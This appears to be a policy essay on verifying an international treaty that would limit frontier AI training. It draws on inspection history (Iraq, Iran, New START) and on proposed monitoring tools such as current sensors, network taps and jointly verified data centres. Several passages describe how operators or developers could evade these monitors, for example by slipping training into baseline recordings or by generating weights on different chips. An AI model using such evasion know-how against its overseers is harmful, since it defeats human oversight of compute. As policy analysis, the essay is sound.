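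In November 2002, with the United States openly preparing for war, the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and removed most of the ways a state can limit an inspection. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, including Saddam's palaces, and stop movement in and out of the site. They could interview people without Iraqi officials in the room. UNMOVIC and the IAEA, not Iraq, chose the inspection teams.

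Inspections resumed within three weeks. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out about 730 inspections at more than 400 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors asked for months more to finish, but the United States and Britain invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991.

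Compelled inspection in Iraq therefore worked much better than most people believed at the time. But it took a lost war, 12 years of sanctions that caused widespread hardship, repeated bombing and finally more than 200,000 soldiers near Iraq's borders. It also required that no permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to protect Iraq. Nobody could put the United States or China in that position. The Council might compel a smaller state to accept inspection if all five permanent members thought its data centres were as dangerous as Iraq's weapons.

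### What American checks on exported chips have achieved

Countries that export chips have more practical leverage. US Commerce Department officers can check on foreign buyers only if the host government agrees. In China, Ministry of Commerce officials accompany them under a 2004 understanding.

By 2022 China had not allowed a check for about two years, partly because of the pandemic. On 7 October that year, the day it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, the Commerce Department announced a policy with two deadlines:

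- If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the department starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then lose licence exemptions for sales to that company and need a signed statement from it about how it will use the goods.
- If another 60 days pass without a check, the department starts moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for almost anything they want to sell it, and the department refuses most applications.

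The company is penalised for its government's refusal, even if the company would have welcomed the visit. This may be unfair, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its own government. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that same day. China soon allowed checks again, and in December the department removed about 25 of them. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still refusing checks. In August 2023 the department removed another 27 Chinese names from the Unverified List.

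This is probably the best evidence that trade pressure can secure inspections in China. But the concession was modest. Each check was made by appointment and covered particular goods at one company, and none gave officers a right to search a data centre. Russia had little reason to give in, because it had already lost most of its access to American technology after invading Ukraine.

The department's regulations still allow it to move a company to the Entity List over a host government's sustained lack of cooperation. The 60-day deadlines come from an internal memorandum, which officials can change or quietly ignore, and it is unclear how strictly officials apply the deadlines in late 2026.

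Even if applied strictly, the deadlines are far too long for an AI treaty. At the faster speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish about 100 training runs of 10²⁴ operations in 120 days. An AI treaty would need deadlines measured in days, and suppliers would have to be ready to stop shipments as soon as a deadline passed.

### Whether chip supply could buy access

An exporter could also make inspectors' access a condition of sale from the start. If Malaysia ordered 100,000 chips in five yearly deliveries, for example, the contract could allow each new delivery only after inspectors had counted the chips already delivered. A US rule of October 2024 similarly made it easier for approved foreign data centres to get chips if they agreed, among other things, to on-site reviews by US officials.

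The leverage lasts only while the buyer wants more chips. After the fifth delivery, Malaysia would have all 100,000. If 5% failed each year and Malaysia could not replace them, it would still have about 86,000 three years later. They would fall behind newer chips, which matters to a country competing at the frontier, but much less to one that only wants to train a single banned model. Exporters would do better to sell in small batches and to make maintenance and spare parts depend on inspectors' access too.

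Supply conditions also put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are less capable than Nvidia's best, but China can partly make up for that by using more of them. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, so the government evidently did not see those sales as a benefit to China. Each new Chinese chip factory weakens the threat to withhold supply. Earlier export controls gave China a strong reason to build these factories, and new conditions on access would strengthen it.

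Smuggling is another way around an embargo. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods. If 140,000 H100s were in one place and worked together perfectly, they could reach the draft AI treaty's limit in about two hours. Smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered and hard to maintain, but they still weaken a supplier's threat of an embargo, and they end up in buildings that inspectors don't know about.

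Finally, conditions on chip supply are hard to enforce against the supplier that imposes them. If the United States refused inspectors, another country would have to cut off its supplies. Taiwan could do so in theory, and so could the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Neither is likely to try, since both depend on the United States for their defence.

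### Penalties and the decision to join

The draft AI treaty combines most of these tools. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, followed by ordinary international pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. The last resort is sabotage or military attack, which Article XII allows.

The UN Charter allows states to use military force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it overrides other treaties. A country outside the AI treaty has not consented to its terms. Bombing that country's data centre would be lawful only if the Council had approved or if training a model counted as an armed attack, which very few lawyers would accept today.

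A more common objection is that harsh penalties keep states from joining at all. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that governments rarely use the sanctions they have, and that help and persuasion do more for compliance. The NPT fits their argument fairly well, since it contains no penalties and almost every country has joined. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states often comply with mild treaties because those treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. They argued that a treaty that demands a real sacrifice needs real punishment. Their reply carries more weight here because a halt to frontier AI would be a very large sacrifice.

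The objection can be stated as a comparison. A government that intends to comply will join if

gain from membership − (chance of a mistaken penalty × its cost) > gain from staying out − cost of pressure on outsiders.

Suppose, using invented figures, that membership is worth $10 billion to a country and staying out is worth nothing. If the country sees a 5% chance of a mistaken accusation that would cost it $300 billion, the expected loss is $15 billion, more than membership is worth, so it stays out. If outsiders also lose $8 billion because they cannot buy chips, joining becomes the better choice, at a net loss of $5 billion instead of $8 billion. This illustrates why Scher and colleagues want to put pressure on countries that stay out as well as offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. The drawback is that the country joins a treaty that leaves it worse off than if nobody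 had proposed one, so its government would have every reason to do the minimum and to leave when it could.

An agreement would be more attractive to join if mistaken penalties were less likely, and it could still punish cheating. Other states could stop chip deliveries within days of a refused visit and resume them as soon as inspectors got in. A government with an innocent reason for the delay would then lose little, while one that kept inspectors out for a year would lose a year's chips. Military action would need much stronger evidence than a refusal to admit inspectors. Smaller countries might still reasonably ask for the automatic penalties to apply to the United States and China as well.

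## Monitoring that needs less entry

A refusal to admit inspectors does less damage if some evidence comes from outside the data centre or from devices left inside it between visits. The table compares four ways of getting such evidence, of which only the first needs no consent from the state under suspicion.

| Method | Consent to install | Consent to repair | Consent to read | How a state could end it |
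| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and other national technical means | None | None | None | Hide the activity |
| Cameras and seals | Host state | Host state, at every service visit | None if the pictures leave automatically, otherwise the host state | Switch them off or take them out |
| Sensors and network taps in a data centre | Host state and, in practice, the operator | The same | The inspected state must supply the data behind the record | Unplug them or withhold the data |
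| Jointly verified data centre | The state where it stands | The same | Both governments, which agree what results may leave | Stop sending data or, as host, close it |

### Watching from outside

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that had entered its airspace without permission. By August the United States was photographing Soviet bases from a satellite, which needed no permission because no state is sovereign in orbit. The two countries' 1972 missile treaties made this kind of spying part of arms control. Each side accepted that the other would check compliance by "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with those means or hide weapons from them.

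The missile treaty of 1987 allowed each side, up to six times a year, to require the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at certain bases within six hours and bring the missiles outside for satellites to photograph. A similar clause for AI could require an operator to shut down one hall for an hour while a satellite measured how much the site cooled.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both a promise of non-interference and a ban on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten such promises and all seven such bans in their database come from two-party treaties, but they go too far in saying that a similar promise in an AI treaty with many members would be novel.

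Satellites can find a large data centre and track its construction. Infrared images could also reveal undeclared centres by their heat, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But training AI and modelling the climate can use similar amounts of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would falsely indicate training. Satellite evidence can therefore justify a question or a visit, but it cannot show that a government broke a limit on training.

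A model's published weights are a newer source of outside evidence. In November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue reported that these weights can retain traces of the chip that generated their random starting values, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, but not on an H100. His method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had already named it.

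This method did not require anyone to enter a Chinese data centre, but it works only on models whose weights are public. It also cannot show where the chips were, so a company might have rented them abroad. Now that developers know about the method, they could evade it by generating the starting values on a different chip.

An international inspectorate would have no spy satellites of its own. It could buy commercial images, as the IAEA does, or accept tips from governments. American satellite pictures of Yongbyon helped the IAEA greatly in 1993. But an inspectorate that depended on American pictures would find it hard to persuade China that it was neutral, and most of its member states could not check the pictures themselves.

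### Cameras, seals and Iran's decision in 2022

The model safeguards agreement lets the IAEA use cameras and seals, and the Additional Protocol lets it transmit their data to Vienna automatically. In an AI data centre, a camera could show whether anyone had carried servers out, and a seal could show whether anyone had opened a server, but neither would show what the chips were computing.

If 5% of 10,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to break about ten seals a week to replace them. Inspectors would need to visit frequently, live nearby or let the operator replace chips in front of a camera.

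Iran's case is the best test of how well such equipment survives a political dispute. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States had left the deal, Iran stopped applying these extra measures. The cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions.

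Even servicing the cameras then required separate negotiations. After an attack on a workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed the four cameras there, one of which had been destroyed. Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs might have used the cameras to plan the attack, which Rafael Grossi called absurd. The agency could not install new ones until December, and the recording from the destroyed camera was never found.

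On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran switched off some of the monitoring equipment the same day and told the agency that 27 cameras had to be removed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that unless monitoring resumed within three or four weeks, the agency would be unable to reconstruct what Iran had been doing. Monitoring did not resume in time, and although some cameras went back up in 2023, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had built.

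More than 40 other cameras stayed in place because Iran's safeguards agreement, which Iran still recognised, required them. That obligation gave them some protection, so an AI treaty should name its cameras and sensors in the text rather than leave them to a side deal that a government can drop after an unwelcome vote.

Iran also held the recordings, so when it ended the arrangement, it kept more than 15 months of footage that the IAEA had never seen. If the cameras had transmitted their pictures every day, the agency would have lost only what happened afterwards. Governments will resist live pictures from inside a data centre, but each camera could instead send out a digital fingerprint of its recording. The state could still withhold the recording, but could not alter it undetected.

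Everyone at least knew about the removal immediately, and Grossi's three or four weeks left some time for diplomacy. But ten thousand H100s could finish a training run at the draft AI treaty's limit in 1.2 days, so other governments would have to agree in advance how to respond when a camera stopped recording.

### What verification hardware could do in 2026

The most widely used monitoring equipment checks where chips are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, and the company will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install it. The tool lets Nvidia confirm a chip's identity and location during US Commerce Department inspections, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report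 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for stopping smugglers.

Here the buyer consents by signing a contract, and the host state may have no say unless it objects, as some will. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors". Nvidia denied it. China would be very unlikely to accept treaty evidence from a tool that an American company runs for American export control. The tool also doesn't show what the chips are computing.

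A current sensor that clips around a power cable does address this question. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Earlier researchers had mostly trained software on examples of both permitted and banned work. Kimpson says their approach identified ordinary training with about 97% or 98% accuracy, but in one study it caught a disguised form of training only 43% of the time.

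Kimpson's software learned what the chip's current looked like during permitted work, which meant running a finished model or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It was given no examples of training. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in total, including ordinary training and five ways of hiding it, such as alternating it with permitted work. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. When it monitored the chip continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden by alternation, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

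The result is impressive for one chip running a small model. But if each of 10,000 chips raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so inspectors could ignore most false alarms by looking for alarms on many chips at once. Kimpson did not test this method, or test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting its disguise to fool it. The sensor is not yet reliable enough to start an inspection automatically.

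The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If inspectors accidentally leave out one kind of permitted work, the system usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors are recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the system miss a training run that shared the chip with permitted work. The system raised no extra alarms and still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

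Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip was doing during the recording. They would probably have to return whenever the operator introduced a new model or changed its software. Kimpson writes that an outsider can measure the current without the operator's cooperation. But his method needs temporary access to the operator's hardware, and the operator must never be able to touch the sensor afterwards.

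*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the data cables instead, with a network tap on every cable that leaves the site. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable, and a device turns the copied data into digital fingerprints. The inspectorate receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspectorate can pick an hour at random and require the operator to send that hour's data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the fingerprints and comply with the rules.

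An operator could still train a banned model inside the building, but would find it very hard to send the model out through a cable unnoticed. Someone could still carry it out on a drive, so the site would also need guards or searches. The April version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) does not cover undeclared data centres or how to determine whether a declared computation is allowed.

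Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be added to existing data centres, either at the boundary or inside. Rival governments would not have to trust each other's processors, because each could check the simple optical parts and compare the results. But the June paper describes a design and gives only a cost estimate for a demonstration device, equal to employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

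Monitoring built into the chips is further from use. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because they are meant for finding faults and software can access them. He describes another design in which each chip has an allowance of computation that runs down as it works. By his figures, the extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. He knows of no working prototype.

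Under an allowance, a state that expelled inspectors would risk losing the use of its chips, which would stop when the allowance ran out. An allowance is therefore the only measure discussed here that could still limit what a state did after a decision like Iran's. But a foreign body that could refuse to renew the allowance could also shut down a country's data centres, which very few governments would accept.

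The physicist Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the American company Gladstone AI, said in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) also concludes that the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is a self-described non-expert who used AI for the research, but Kimpson's single chip and the unbuilt network tap support the conclusion that the tools are not ready.

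### A data centre that both sides trust

Fingerprints are useful only if somebody can check the data behind them, and no company would send its training data to a rival government. Harack and colleagues therefore propose combining simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with a "mutually verified data centre". Both governments would inspect this centre, which would then run checks without exposing the data.

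Suppose China declares that a data centre in Shenzhen spent March running a finished model for customers. The American side picks some moments from the record, and China sends the matching data to the joint centre. Machines there repeat the computation and compare the results. If they match, only a confirmation leaves the building. Each side could bring its own machines and compare their results, so neither would have to rely on the other's.

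The two sides would not need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction f of the record is false and each check of a false part exposes it, the chance of missing the fraud after n random checks is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A banned run of 1.2 days takes up 4% of a 30-day month, so about 74 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. On 100,000 chips, the same run would take up 0.4% of the month's capacity, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 750 checks.

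Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. The operator would have to record details such as how many requests each chip processed at once. Without these records, an honest operator could fail the check, or a dishonest one could blame a mismatch on rounding.

The joint centre could check only declared work, so finding an undeclared building would still take satellites, sales records or informants.

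The centre would also have to be on some state's territory. The Chinese government could close a centre in China and seize its contents. A centre in Switzerland would require China to send its secrets abroad, though it could stop at any time. Two centres, one on each side's territory, would probably be easiest to accept, because each government could keep its data at home and would have something to lose by expelling the other's staff. No government is publicly known to have started building such a centre.

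### Who has done the inspecting

All of these methods except satellites still need people to install and maintain equipment, and governments have to decide whose staff will do this. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied the same Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used. They found that the two parties used their own inspectors in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties (95%).

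The other 38 mechanisms are in treaties with many members. States inspected each other in 53% of these mechanisms. In the other 47%, an institution supplied the inspectors, either a body that the treaty created (26%) or an existing one (21%).

Institutions handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they supplied the inspectors in only 21% of all mechanisms. They were eight to nine times as likely as states' own inspectors to use remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for making continuous monitoring the main part of an AI inspectorate's work. The difference does not show that remote monitoring needs an institution, though the IAEA can spread the cost of cameras over hundreds of sites and many years. Washington and Moscow may have needed cameras less because both had satellites.

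Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues say 31, but the difference hardly affects the percentages. A bigger limitation is that the database records what treaties provide for, not whether those provisions worked. It would count the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention even though no state has used it.

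### From Votkinsk to New START

The resident inspections at Votkinsk show how rivals can check each other with little entry. The Soviet factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Parts of the two missiles looked alike. Without entering the factory, American inspectors could patrol the perimeter, measure large loads at the gate and look inside up to eight missile canisters a year. They also had an X-ray machine. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a rocket motor plant at Magna, near Salt Lake City.

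In March 1990 a dispute over the X-ray machine led the factory's managers to send out several missiles without scans. The Americans could not stop the shipments, but they knew about them immediately. Scanning resumed, and resident inspectors stayed at both plants until the inspection period ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, no inspectors were left under the treaty to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

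At a data centre, inspectors at the gate would also need a tap on the network cables and a meter on the power supply. Both could be installed at the boundary, so the inspectors would rarely have to go inside.

New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, let each side carry out 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It said that sanctions, closed airspace and visa problems kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors had no such trouble. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still travel.

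Reciprocity had made inspections acceptable, but it also gave Russia a reason to stop them. If its inspectors really could not travel, Russia was giving access without getting any in return. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty, and that June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Inspections never restarted, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

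The United States could still use satellites to count Russian missile silos and submarines, but it could no longer send inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried. The problem would be worse for AI, because satellites can count data centres but the limits would apply to what happens inside them.

### Would the United States and China rather inspect each other?

An exchange between the two countries would avoid some of the objections to a global body. Neither government would have to accept inspectors or rules chosen by a hundred others, which should matter to an American president who rejects "globalist" regulation. Each would know that mistreating the other's inspectors would put its own at risk, and neither could object to the other's inspectors because of their nationality.

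The fear of espionage would be greater, however. An IAEA inspector from Kenya is at least supposed to withhold what she learns from her own government. A Chinese official in Texas would be working for the government that American companies most want to keep out, and Chinese companies would have the same concern about an American official in Shenzhen. Keeping both officials at the boundary, and leaving the sensitive checks to sealed equipment and the joint centre, would ease this fear more than any promise of confidentiality.

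Equal terms might also be hard to define. Suppose the United States had 300 data centres under the agreement and China had 100. If each side could make 20 visits a year, China could inspect a fifteenth of the American sites, while the United States could inspect a fifth of the Chinese sites. If each could visit a fifth of the other's sites, the United States would have to accept 60 visits a year and China only 20. The two governments would also need agreements with countries that host their companies' data centres, just as the 1987 treaty needed agreements with countries that hosted missile bases.

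Daley raises a more basic doubt. He thinks mutual monitoring makes sense when neither side expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that does expect this has little reason to let its rival see how far ahead it is. The country that is behind would be keener on monitoring, and its keenness would make the leader suspicious.

Ratification is another obstacle. Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. A smaller agreement might not need that vote. Congress approved the first US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles in 1972 by an ordinary joint resolution, although verification relied on satellites and no foreign inspectors were allowed into the country.

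Chennery and colleagues recommend that each government begin by overseeing its own AI laboratories while diplomats prepare an international inspectorate for later. Domestic oversight would raise no question of sovereignty, but it would give China no evidence about data centres in the United States. The two countries could also run a small exchange, with perhaps one declared data centre in each, a few resident inspectors at the gate, and power meters that both sides had tested. The exchange would probably meet fewer sovereignty objections than a global body with a right to enter hundreds of sites, mainly because it would require much less access. It would also be easier to end, since either government could send the inspectors home.
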